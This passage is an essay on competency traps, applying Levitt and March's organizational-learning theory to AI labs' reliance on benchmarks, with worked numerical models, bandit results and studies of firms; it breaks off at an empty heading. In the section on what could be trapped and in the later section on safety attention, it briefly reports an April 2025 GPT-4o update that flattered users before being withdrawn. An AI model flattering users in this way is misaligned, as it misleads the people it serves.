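# Competency traps and benchmark-driven AI development

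## What a competency trap is, and how AI labs use benchmarks

A competency trap occurs when an organization keeps using an inferior method because it has become good at it. Each success encourages the organization to use the method more, which improves its skill, so it never practices a better method enough to see the advantages. The idea comes from organization theory, the branch of social science that studies how firms and other organizations make decisions. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) research have lately raised a similar concern about AI labs, the companies and institutes that build large AI models. These labs guide much of their work by scores on standard tests. The critics fear that becoming good at raising these scores leads labs to neglect other lines of research, and perhaps safety as well.

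### How success can trap an organization

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, started from three observations about how organizations behave. First, most action follows routines, which include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs, and these routines outlast the people who created them. Second, routines change in small steps, more in response to past results than to forecasts. Third, people judge results against targets, and they distinguish much more sharply between hitting and missing a target than between a near miss and a bad one. They therefore tend to repeat a routine that has met its target.

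Repetition also makes the routine better. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as more were built, roughly following C_n = C_1 × n^(−a), where C_n is the labour cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by about a fifth.

Levitt and March describe a competency trap as a situation in which "favorable performance with an inferior procedure" leads an organization to gather more experience with that procedure, leaving it with too little experience with a superior one to make the superior one worth using. This can happen when an organization chooses between routines while it is still improving at them. Suppose that, with perfect skill, an old method would solve 70 of 100 tasks and a new one would solve 90. After years of practice, a team solves 65 with the old method,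 but it solves only 50 on its first attempt with the new one. If the team chooses by results, it will stay with the old method and keep practicing that one instead of the new one.

One of their examples is the standard typewriter keyboard. According to the usual account, typists learned the QWERTY layout because the successful early machines had it. When August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936, trained typists would have had to type worse for a while before they improved, and few switched.

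Levitt and March did not think competency traps were inevitable. Organizations tend to escape them when the new method has much more potential than the old one. An organization that quickly picks favourites among methods is more likely to settle on a poor one, but getting better at a new method quickly reduces that risk.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described the choice more generally as one between exploitation, which means refining and using methods an organization already knows, and exploration, which means trying methods whose returns are uncertain, delayed or hard to measure. An organization that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and little skill, while one that only exploits gets stuck with a method that is merely adequate. March built two simulation models of the problem and argued that organizations tend to favor exploitation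 because its benefits come soon, are easy to see and go to people close to the work. The benefits of exploration often come late and may go to somebody else. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, added that organizations that learn this way tend to overlook the long run, distant places and failures.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the basic method is to split a dataset into a training set, which developers may use however they like, and a test set, which is used to rank their systems. MMLU, a well-known language benchmark, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

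Few datasets start out as benchmarks. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how one team picks a dataset, sometimes just because it is convenient, and later teams have to use the same one to show that they have done better. Comparing methods on the same data is still useful. In the early 1960s, two researchers at Bell Labs tested a published method for reading hand-printed characters on their own dataset, which they later shared with other labs. The method was 19.6% accurate on their data, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported.

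A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or users' votes. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it had become the de facto standard for comparing generative models by spring 2025.

"Evaluation", or "eval", is the broader term for any structured test of a model's abilities or safety, whether public or internal. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates capability evals, which start with a low pass rate and give a team "a hill to climb", from regression evals, which check that a system still does what it used to do. Once the pass rate is high, a capability eval can become a regression eval that runs continuously. It is then a routine in Levitt and March's sense, because it keeps running after the people who wrote it have left.

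### Where scores enter a lab's work

Developers use benchmark scores long before they release a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers assembled 43 test tasks. They used an easy suite to make decisions with little compute by testing small models, such as those with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used another suite to guide the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. They held back four benchmarks as a check on the rest.

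*Zuse* (2026), a decision model for European languages, shows how many choices can depend on such suites. Its developers consulted a public English suite when choosing data, and combined it with a European suite of 20,044 items to select models, diagnose errors and plan later runs. They estimated the European suite's margin of error at about half a point or somewhat more, and when they retrained on identical data, two small-model results moved by up to half a point. A team that adopts a change because it gained half a point may therefore be learning from chance. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have found what works but are wrong about how their actions and results are linked.

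Later in training, scores can shape the model directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this works in reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. At that time, OpenAI also looked at several kinds of evidence before a release: automatic evals of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety evals, and small live tests with users.

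After release, companies use the scores as advertising to attract customers and investors, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of earlier criticism. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) regard the scores in release announcements as a curated subset of what labs test internally. So published scores are an uncertain guide to what a lab optimizes from day to day.

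### What could be trapped

Parts of the competency trap idea closely match how AI labs use benchmarks. A benchmark score is a target, a lab's training code and test suites are routines, and engineers get better at whatever the scores lead them to repeat. The "inferior method" is harder to identify because it could be any of several things, and the trap would work differently for each.

An AI lab's competency trap could form around a training recipe: a mix of data, a model design and a long list of settings. Engineers have tuned every setting for the current recipe, so a new recipe tried for a week with those settings will probably lose. A lab can fall into this trap on its own, and can get out on its own by giving the new recipe a fair trial. Testing on small models takes little compute, which makes escape easier, provided that what wins on small models also wins on large ones.

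The familiar procedure in a competency trap could be a whole research programme that many groups share. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best existing score. A young approach usually can't do that, and no single group has much reason to keep developing it while it scores poorly. As Levitt and March remarked of experiments in general, those who copy a success often gain more than those who tried it first.

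The competency could also be a way of testing. A lab may become expert at building and beating tests that a computer can grade, but remain poor at slower methods such as long observation of real use. This is the hardest case because a higher score can show that a training recipe is better, but no score on the existing tests can show that a different kind of test would have been better. Levitt and March argued more generally that organizations can change their working routines without changing how they judge success, and that experience is a weak guide for choosing between ways of judging it. So a lab could replace its training methods every year and still be in this trap.

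According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought an April 2025 update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, but the company released it after evaluations and user tests looked good. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. The episode is evidence that OpenAI had given such testing too little weight, but it is hardly evidence of a competency trap yet, since the company promised to correct the imbalance.

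### What the trap is not

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes a problem with measures. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. When labs push to raise a score, it may become a worse measure of real ability. A competency trap is instead a problem with the choice of method, and it can occur even when the measure is flawless. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the test was accurate, and the old method did solve more tasks that month.

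Overfitting is a narrower problem than a competency trap. A model overfits when it picks up quirks of particular test items and so scores better on them than on fresh items of the same kind. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly, see their score each time, and may gradually fit their entries to the hidden data. Testing on fresh items would reveal overfitting but not a competency trap, because the well-practised method would still score best.

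In image recognition, at least, models largely kept their rankings from one dataset to another, although their accuracy scores did not carry over, according to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. This was true even on ImageNot, a set of noisy web data designed to be as unlike the standard ImageNet as possible. The result is encouraging evidence that benchmarks can rank models reliably, but it doesn't show whether anyone had developed the best method enough to enter it.

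Healthy specialization is harder to distinguish from a competency trap because the two look the same from outside. Levitt and March counted specialization as an advantage whenever the procedure people practice also has the highest potential. A field in which nearly everyone works on one kind of model may have found the best kind, so narrowness alone isn't evidence of a trap.

Two recent papers have similar titles but different subjects. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) treat benchmarking as a structural injustice, in which rewards accumulate at powerful labs and research paths narrow even if nobody does anything wrong. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) is about the theoretical assumptions that designers build into a benchmark, often without stating them. Neither argument depends on practice making an inferior method look good.

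### Three conditions for a real trap

A competency trap requires that a better alternative exists, which people easily take for granted. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputed the standard story that the QWERTY keyboard persisted despite the superior Dvorak layout, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) presents the same case for general readers. Much of Dvorak's reputation rested on a wartime US Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the study measured the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the QWERTY group's apparent gain almost by half. By one expert's account, Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself. These flaws remove much of the evidence that QWERTY is inferior, which undermines the textbook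 example of a competency trap, though they do not prove the layouts equal.

In a competency trap, the alternative looks worse because people lack practice with it. The sign is a method that starts behind but gains quickly once people put effort into it. A lab that passes over a good method because it costs too much has a different problem. For comparisons between language models, the Max Planck essay recommends giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, so that a worse model cannot win just because it trained more on the task. Giving two engineering teams equal practice would be much harder.

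The feedback in use shows the old method ahead because it records only where each method stands today. A lab that also plots how fast each method improves may see that the new one is about to overtake it. At least one better method has succeeded in a field full of benchmarks. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, quickly displaced the recurrent networks that had long been standard for text. Transformers were much easier to scale up, which fits Levitt and March's view that large differences in potential unsettle the status quo.

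### Three claims to test

The worry about AI labs combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The mildest is that labs tune their models to metrics. Labs are fairly open about this. Anthropic's guide lists defining "metrics researchers can optimize against" as a benefit of evals, though it also warns that one-sided evals produce one-sided optimization. It is still unclear how far the tuning goes and what its downsides are.

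A stronger claim is that tuning to metrics narrows research. It does not necessarily do so, since labs could pursue the same score using many different methods. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, cites an argument that frequent benchmarking favours small gains over risky long-term work. It also notes that there is little evidence on how researchers in different subfields use leaderboards day to day.

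The remaining claim is that tuning to metrics narrows the attention labs pay to safety. In May 2025, the safety evals that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch, and it had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. It committed to changing this. The gap would be evidence of a competency trap only if it came from long practice with the existing metrics, and it may have been an ordinary oversight.

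The competency trap is only an analogy for AI development until evidence supports it, and there are reasons to doubt that it fits. Levitt and March were writing about organizations that learn mostly from whatever experience they happen to have, whereas an AI lab can compare an old and a new method in controlled experiments, which ought to make the trap easier to escape. But quick comparisons also let a lab pick its favourite methods early, and Levitt and March argue that picking early leads organizations to specialize in the wrong thing.

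## Formal models of how successful learning gets stuck

A lab that can run controlled experiments still has to decide how long to run them and what to do when the new method loses. Formal models reduce this decision to a few numbers. They describe hypothetical learners, so they are not evidence that any real lab is in a trap, but they show what must be true for a trap to form.

### A trap in numbers

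Suppose a team does the same job over and over and can use either of two methods. It has used method A for years, has nothing left to learn about it, and scores 57 every time. Method B is new, and the team gets better at it with use. After n earlier uses, B scores

100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9^n)

B's potential is 100, which its score approaches with practice. A beginner's score starts 60% below that, and each use removes a tenth of the remaining shortfall. B's first four trials therefore give 40, 46, 51.4 and 56.3, all below A's score. The fifth gives 60.6, which is above it.

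After four trials with B, the team's total is 34.3 points lower than it would have been with A. Later trials make up the difference, and after the eighth, B is 2.3 points ahead overall. Each further use adds to the lead by an amount that rises toward 43 points. A team that knew the formula and expected to do the job at least eight times would switch to B.

A team that judges B on one trial sees it score 40, compares that with A's 57, and goes back to A for good. The team's record of B is accurate but covers only that trial. No later result can correct the decision, because A keeps scoring 57 and B improves only when someone uses it.

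The example also reproduces the two effects of learning speed that Levitt and March took from earlier work by Herriott, Levinthal and March (1985). Quick improvement at B helps, because if each use of B removed 30% of the remaining shortfall instead of 10%, B would score 58 on its second trial, and a team that tried it twice would switch. If each use removed only 3%, B would need 12 trials to overtake A and 25 to make up for the early losses.

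A team that revises its opinion of a method too strongly after each result can abandon the method before its scores improve. Suppose a team expects B to score 70 and keeps using it as long as its estimate stays above 57. If the team moves its estimate halfway toward each new result, the estimate drops to 55 after one trial and the team quits. If it moves only a fifth of the way, the estimate drops to 64, then 60.4, 58.6 and 58.1, and begins to rise with the fifth result, so the team escapes the trap. But if B never improves and always scores 40, the slower team wastes three trials on it, while the quicker team wastes one.

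The size of the gap in potential also matters, as Levitt and March said. With a potential of 150 instead of 100, B would score 60 on its first use and there would be no trap. With a potential of 70, it would need 13 trials to overtake A and 32 to make up the losses. Small improvements are thus the easiest to miss, though missing them loses the least. Missing a larger improvement loses more, and a large difference in potential protects a team only if some of it shows at the start. With a potential of 140, B would open at 56, one point below A, and a team that gave up after one trial would eventually forgo 83 points per use.

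### Why a patient learner makes the same mistake

Even far-sighted learners can fall into a competency trap. *Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) compared alternatives that perform well at first and worse with practice against alternatives that perform poorly at first and better with practice, giving both the same expected value. Learners came to prefer the alternatives that started well, and so did a rational learner that looked ahead and followed an optimal strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. A long horizon and a decent research budget may therefore not be enough to protect a lab.

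The cause, on their account, is that learners correct overestimates of a method but not underestimates. A team that overrates a method keeps using it and lowers its opinion when the results disappoint, but a team that underrates one stops using it and so gets no results that could raise its opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, had named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones as well. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to learners who use a method less, rather than abandoning it, when they think poorly of it. So a lab that gives an unpromising approach a small share of its effort may still end up underrating it.

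In an essay for Warwick Business School, Denrell describes thousands of simulations with four kinds of alternative: those that start badly and improve, start well and decline, start well and stay good, or start badly and stay bad. Those that start badly and improve look the same at first as those that stay bad. He concludes that falling into a competency trap is the rational choice, and that accounts of famous corporate failures rely heavily on hindsight.

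In the worked example, suppose the job will come up 20 times and results are so noisy that a team needs four trials to tell whether B is improving. If B never improves, the team loses 4 × 17 = 68 points on those trials. If B does improve, using it all 20 times gains about 333 points over A. Trying B is worthwhile if p × 333 is greater than (1 − p) × 68, where p is the chance that a slow starter improves, so p must be above about 17%. If only one slow starter in ten improves, the team is right to try none of them, even though it will miss a much better method in one case out of ten. With ten jobs ahead instead of 20, p would have to be above 63%.

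Denrell's essay goes further, reporting that the algorithm chose the trap even when it had the information that the alternative would start badly and then improve. That can't hold for every set of numbers, because a team that knew B's formula and had eight jobs left would switch. The result makes more sense if the algorithm had only the information that some alternatives improve, not which ones. The equal expected values in Denrell and Le Mens also limit the result. When two alternatives are worth the same on average, preferring the one that does well early is a bias, but it doesn't lower the expected value. In a full competency trap, the alternative that improves later must be better.

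Computer scientists call the same problem "improving multi-armed bandits", after a row of slot machines whose payouts rise the more someone plays them. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) considers k options, each with a reward that grows with use at a diminishing rate, as method B's does. In one example, two options improve at the same pace until each has been used for half the available time. After that, one levels off and the other keeps rising. A team that splits its time evenly runs out of time just as the difference would appear, and gets half the total reward it would have got from using only the better option.

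The paper gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of roughly √k of the best possible total, where k is the number of options, if the maximum reward of the best option is given in advance. For 25 options, that factor is about 5. The paper also shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A follow-up, *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025), has a guarantee that weakens with (k + 1)^(α/(1 + α)), where α is a positive constant, so extra options still make the problem harder. These results apply to worst-case learning curves. Real curves are probably more regular, and a lab that can predict where a curve is heading from its early points faces an easier problem.

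*Cautious Exploitation* separates problems of discovery, where the hard part is finding a good action among many, from problems of evaluation, where the alternative has already been found and the hard part is judging it. The competency trap is a problem of evaluation. The team in the example already had method B, so generating more ideas would not have helped much.

### What successful organizations overlook

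Levinthal and March moved from the single choice between methods to the whole organization. They explained, mostly in words, why learning leads organizations to neglect distant times, distant places and failures.

An organization's long-term prospects suffer because learning at one level reduces the pressure to learn at another. A defence manufacturer that responds to a shrinking military budget by finding customers abroad has solved its immediate problem, and has less reason to ask whether it should be making something else. An organization's skills also tie it to the conditions in which it acquired them. Ford became very good at making the Model T cheaply, and then had to shut its factory for a long time to change over to the Model A. An AI lab whose engineers can always get small improvements from the current training recipe may similarly put off asking whether it needs a different one.

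Power makes this worse. A firm with a strong market position can set industry standards and make others adjust, so it can plan without worrying much about surprises. It gets better at influencing its surroundings but loses practice at responding to them. If conditions then change in ways it can't control, it may not have time to relearn how to respond. Levinthal and March called this the trap of power. A lab that helps define the tests the whole field uses to compare models has a little of this power, because it can organize its work around a test it understands better than anyone else. The parallel is limited, though, because rivals can still beat the lab on its own test.

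Levinthal and March used "distant places" to mean the wider system an organization belongs to. When one firm explores and finds something good, the discovery spreads and others can use it, but the firm that explored bears the cost of the failures alone. Successful exploration is therefore a public good, and the best strategy for each firm is often to wait and copy, which leaves nothing to copy if every firm does it.

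Suppose again that one slow starter in ten improves. On the earlier numbers, a lab that tests a slow starter for its own benefit can expect to gain 0.1 × 333 points and lose 0.9 × 68, a net loss of about 28. If ten labs would all adopt the method if it turned out well, and only one has to test it, the expected gain to the field is 10 × 33.3 − 61.2, or about 272 points. Each lab is right to leave the test to another, but the field forgoes that gain if they all do. Denrell's advice that no firm should try to avoid the trap may therefore be sound for each firm but bad for firms as a group.

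The arithmetic assumes that one lab's gain isn't another's loss. Labs that compete for rank have even less reason to explore in public, because a method that everyone copies gives nobody a lead. Secrecy restores some of the incentive but slows the spread of new methods. Levinthal and March also noted that a firm doing its own research is better able to understand and use the research of others. A field could therefore settle into a state where everyone explores a lot because there is much to absorb, or one where hardly anyone does. The field may not need individual firms to escape the trap, because new firms replace the rigid ones that fail. Levinthal and March thought this might be quite efficient for the system, though not for the firms.

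Learners overlook failures because they settle into what they do competently and so experience fewer of them. Organizations also promote people who have succeeded, some of them through luck, and those people tend to underestimate risk. The problem is worst for rare events. Levinthal and March's example was nuclear safety, where engineers see almost no disasters and are likely to overestimate their ability to prevent them. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, where a long run of releases without a catastrophe builds confidence even though it is weak evidence about catastrophes that would be rare in any case.

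According to Levinthal and March, a competency trap can break when an organization's expectations of itself rise rapidly, or when false feedback makes exploration look more valuable than it is. Leaderboards could raise expectations in this way. When organizations set their targets by the best performers around them, most fall short, and those that do take more risks. On a public ranking, every lab but one can see that it is behind. In the worked example, a team whose target rises to 65 can no longer be satisfied with method A.

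The team may then fall into the opposite trap. Method B starts at 40, also far below the target, so the team may drop it for method C, and then drop C for method D, without practising any of them long enough. Levinthal and March called this the failure trap and traced it to three facts: most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly until people have experience with them, and targets fall more slowly than they rise.

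### How an organization runs out of disagreement

March's 1991 paper contains two models with different implications. One describes how an organization and its members learn from each other. It distinguishes what each person believes from what the organization treats as established, which March called the organizational code. In an AI lab, this code would include the lab's standard training recipe and accepted beliefs about what works.

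1. March created a "reality" with 30 dimensions, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. They amount to 30 yes-or-no questions with right answers.
2. Each of 50 people starts with a random answer to every question: +1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. On average a person is right about ten questions, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The code starts with no opinion on anything.
3. In every period, people learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, that person adopts it with probability p1. A high p1 means fast socialization.
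4. Meanwhile the organization revises its code by looking at everyone who is right about more questions than the code is. If the majority of this group disagrees with the code on some question, the code keeps its old answer with probability (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number of people in the group who differ from the code minus the number who don't. With p2 at 0.1 and k at 5, the chance of a change is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.
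5. This repeats until the people and the code agree on everything. March ran each setting 80 times, because chance affects every run.

Nobody in the model checks answers against reality. The organization improves only by knowing who is right more often, without knowing what they are right about, so it copies its best people's mistakes along with their insights. A single benchmark score gives a field somewhat similar information. It shows which system did best overall, but not which of the many choices behind that system helped.

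The main result is that slow socialization leads to more knowledge in the end. In the short run, a person gains by adopting the code, since it is more accurate than the average person. But the organization can improve its code only by learning from people who disagree with it. If everyone adopts the code within a few periods, a correct belief held by a minority can disappear before the code incorporates it. March got by far the best results when the code changed quickly and the people changed slowly.

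He also tried mixing fast learners (p1 = 0.9) with slow learners (p1 = 0.1). A mixed group ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. Along the way, the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. Individuals therefore have no obvious personal reason to learn slowly, so the public-good problem also arises within a single organization.

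New staff can serve the same purpose as slow learners. In March's model, each person leaves with some probability in each period and is replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Turnover was only harmful if people learned slowly, but if they learned fast, a moderate amount improved the code, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. The code already contained what the veterans knew, whereas a newcomer was occasionally right about something the code had wrong. A simpler advantage of newcomers is that they have no skill with an old technology to give up. Chapsal and Gueron (2017) describe an agent so skilled with one technology that he never switches to a better one.

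Turnover matters most when reality changes. March let each of the 30 answers flip with a probability of 2% per period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while, then fell to the level of chance and fluctuated around it. Once everyone agrees, nobody knows more than the code, so the organization has nobody left to learn from, and its beliefs stay fixed while the right answers change. At that rate of change, a fixed code loses half of its advantage over guessing about every 17 periods. When 10% of the people left in each period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely. March noted that recruits who already think like the code would be much less useful.

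The advantage of slow learning depends on what people believe at the start. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt March's model from his description and ran each experiment 10,000 times. They confirmed that slow learning produces more knowledge when people start with random beliefs. But when people started with many more wrong beliefs than right ones, organizations made up mostly of fast learners ended with more knowledge. The paper also points out that March argues for a balance between exploration and exploitation, although his results for a stable world favour more exploration throughout.

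Researchers also disagree about how much to explore when conditions change. According to Chanda and colleagues, Posen and Levinthal (2012) used a slot-machine model and found that an even split between exploration and exploitation was best in stable conditions, and that faster change called for more exploitation. One possible explanation is that the benefits of exploring come later, and in a turbulent world a discovery may no longer be true by then. This is a serious problem for the argument that AI needs more exploration because it is changing quickly.

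### When only first place counts

March's other model concerns competition between organizations, and it supplies a reason to take risks. Imagine that each of N rivals produces a result drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One more lab enters with its own mean and standard deviation. Its chance of coming first is

∫ f(x) Φ(x)^N dx

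where f(x) describes how likely the lab is to produce the result x, and Φ(x) is the chance that any one rival does worse than x. An ordinary lab, with the same distribution as everyone else, wins 1 time in N + 1. Working out the integral for two other labs gives the following chances.

| Lab | Mean | Standard deviation | First against one rival | First against two | First against nine | Last among ten |
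|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 50% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| Steady | 0.2 | 0.5 | 57% | 36% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Risky | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 37% | 17.9% | 17.9% |

The steady lab is better than its rivals on average and beats any one of them more often than not. Against nine rivals, however, it comes first less than half as often as an ordinary lab, because winning in a field of ten takes an exceptional result and the steady lab hardly ever has one. It also almost never comes last. The steady lab would need a mean of about 0.5 to get back to a 10% chance of winning, whereas the risky lab would still win about 10% of the time even if its mean fell to nearly −0.6.

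Practice usually makes results both better and more predictable. If predictability rises faster than average performance, an organization can become more competent but less likely to finish first among its rivals. As the number of rivals grows without limit, average performance stops affecting the chance of finishing first. March suggested that several independent projects may therefore beat a single coordinated one in such a contest, even if they do worse on average. He also expected weaker competitors to gamble first and force stronger ones to follow.

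A race for the top of a leaderboard may reward risk in the same way, and so push against the competency trap. But a lab can also gain from variance without exploring. If it makes two independent attempts with ordinary methods and publishes the better one, it has two of the 11 results in the contest, and so an 18.2% chance of coming first, which is about the same as the risky lab's chance. Labs that test several variants of a model and reveal only the best can gain this advantage.

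The reward for risk does not help every new method either. Method B scored 40 on its first trial with no spread, so it would lose any race held that month. A new method benefits only if it has some chance of a spectacular early result. March thought new technologies often do, because limited experience makes their results more variable.

It is also unclear whether people respond to such contests by taking risks. Balietti and Riedl (2021) note signs that intense competition for a few valuable prizes reduces creativity and increases conformism. This may be compatible with March's calculation, which gives the odds for a lab that can choose its own variance. But a researcher who will lose a job after one bad result may avoid risks so as not to come last.

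### Which assumptions fit AI labs

The numerical example of the trap assumes that a team gets better at a method only by using it. This assumption fits some choices at AI labs better than others. A lab can try a new training recipe on small models, read how others solved its early problems, and sometimes start from a model that someone else has published with its code. These options shorten the period in which B looks worse than A. They help less with an approach that hardly anyone has worked on, because there is little to read or copy. The trap is therefore more plausible for whole research programmes than for individual settings.

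Denrell's argument depends on the learner getting no information about methods it has dropped. AI labs do get such information, from rivals and universities, so one lab's neglect of a method matters less unless the labs judge methods in the same way. In *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024), Levinthal responds to the management slogan about letting a thousand flowers bloom by remarking that the variety is of no consequence if the organization has only one type of "lawnmower", meaning one set of criteria for deciding what to keep. Labs that rely on the same few benchmarks might run very different experiments and still drop the same methods that would have done well later.

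March's mutual-learning model leaves out the direct experiments that AI labs constantly run. It also assumes that people learn only through the organizational code, while researchers talk to one another and change employers. Sharing knowledge in these ways may not help. In a simulation by Lazer and Friedman (2007), which Chanda and colleagues summarize, groups working on a complex problem did better in the short run when information spread efficiently, but worse in the long run. When everyone in a field sees the same scores on the day of release, information is spreading about as efficiently as it can.

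The primacy model assumes that only the winner gains and that there are many contestants. But users can choose an AI model that ranks third because it is cheaper or does one task well, and a lab that earns money from those users has a reason to be reliable. The number of contestants matters even more. If only three labs have a realistic chance at first place, the steady lab wins 36% of the time and the risky one 37%, so the reward for risk nearly disappears. That reward would be much larger on a crowded leaderboard for small open models, where dozens of teams can compete.

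All of these models assume a valid measure of performance. Method A really is worth 57, and March's organization can tell which of its members know more. A lab that picked its best people or models by a flawed test would pass on the flaw along with everything else it learned. The simulations are therefore most relevant to a lab stuck with a training recipe or a field stuck with a research programme. They are much less relevant to a lab stuck with a way of testing. The closest idea here is the trap of power, which Levinthal and March never turned into a model.

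## Evidence from studies of firms

In the example of methods A and B, formulas gave the scores of both methods. Researchers who study real firms can see how a firm did with the method it kept, but not how it would have done after five years of practice with the other one. They therefore test parts of the theory: whether success makes firms repeat themselves, whether repetition crowds out new work, and whether firms are worse off for it later.

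### Process management in photography and paint

The closest parallel to an AI lab that uses benchmark scores to guide development is a company that adopts a process-management programme. These programmes spread widely among businesses in the 1980s and 1990s. Managers map each step of an activity, remove the wasteful steps and make everyone follow what remains. Six Sigma, which began at Motorola, uses statistical measurement to reduce defects to about three per million. Under ISO 9000, a programme of the International Organization for Standardization, companies document their processes and follow them, and outside bodies certify that they do.

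Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, studied how process management programmes affect invention. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, they examined the photography and paint industries from 1980 to 1999. Photography was moving from chemical film to digital technology, while paint makers were mostly cutting costs and reducing solvents. Benner and Tushman counted each firm's ISO 9000 certificates and patents, and measured how much the patents built on knowledge the firm had used in earlier patents.

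As photography firms gained certificates, they produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge that was new to them. Patents that drew up to nearly 40% of their content from the firm's existing knowledge also declined, while those that drew 80% or more from it became more common. The pattern was similar but weaker among paint firms. A follow-up on photography, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, looked at new products instead of patents and found that more process management weakened firms' response to the digital shift.

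The main weakness of this research is that the certificates were not assigned at random. Managers who had decided to concentrate on film, for example, might have sought certificates and cut back on exploration for the same reason. Following firms over many years helps to show which change came first, but it can't rule out that a change of strategy caused both. Patents that build on old knowledge are also not necessarily a mistake, since they may have been the better investment for a paint maker in a stable market.

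Benner argues that companies neglect brand-new technologies when they concentrate on what they can measure, because such technologies are hard to measure. In her example, a company that applies process management to patenting may begin to judge its progress by the number of patents it applies for, and end up with more patents that are each less important.

Companies also extended the programmes to work that didn't suit them. *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* (Benner and Tushman, 2015) recalls that measurable successes in manufacturing encouraged companies to apply the same methods to product development. At the manufacturer 3M, a new chief executive later blamed Six Sigma for making the company value sameness over creativity. Motorola lost its lead in mobile phones after a period of making small improvements to its successful RAZR model. Benner and Tushman acknowledge that these stories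 can't establish cause.

The parallel with benchmarks is imperfect. ISO 9000 standardizes how people work, whereas a benchmark standardizes the result and lets engineers choose the method. A lab trying to raise a benchmark score is therefore freer to try unusual methods than a factory following its manual, but it has less freedom to pursue work that the score would not reflect.

### Old firms and old experience

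If practice ties firms to what they know, the effect should be strongest in older firms. Sørensen and Stuart (2000), summarized in AcaWiki's *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, tested this on semiconductor and biotechnology companies, using patents as the measure and controlling for firm size. Older firms patented more, so they would have ranked as the better innovators on a simple patent count. But they were also more likely to build on their own earlier inventions and to refine older areas of technology, and other inventors made less use of their work.

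A firm's age is a crude measure of practice because many other things change as a firm gets older. Self-citation is also ambiguous, since a company may cite its own patents because it has found a profitable niche. *Radical and Incremental Innovation* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Celik, 2022) shows how such patterns can mislead in the related case of managers' age. Firms with younger managers produced more radical innovations, but firms open to disruption were also more likely to hire younger managers. After the researchers accounted for this sorting, a manager's age still had a small effect.

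Outdated knowledge does seem to hurt firms. In *Technological Obsolescence*, Ma (2021) found that firms whose core technology had become obsolete later had much lower growth and productivity, especially in competitive markets. Their shares did 7% a year worse than those of firms with more current technology, which Ma attributes to systematic overestimates of the obsolete firms' future profits. So even outsiders who study companies for a living can have trouble seeing the problem. Still, a technology can become obsolete because of a discovery that a firm could not have anticipated, however much it explored.

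The organization theorist Barnett describes a "Red Queen" process, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. One firm improves, its rivals learn and catch up, and the first firm has to improve again. Barnett and a colleague tested this idea on the failure rates of banks in Illinois. Banks benefited from recent competition, but competition in the more distant past made them more likely to fail. Having faced many different generations of rivals also harmed them.

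The researchers interpreted the harm from old experience as a competency trap. The timing fits this interpretation, and a study of failure rates includes banks that survived as well as banks that failed. But the researchers inferred the trap from when banks had competed, without observing what the banks did. Competition long ago might have weakened a bank in other ways, for example by using up its capital, even if its methods were up to date.

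### Persistence after success

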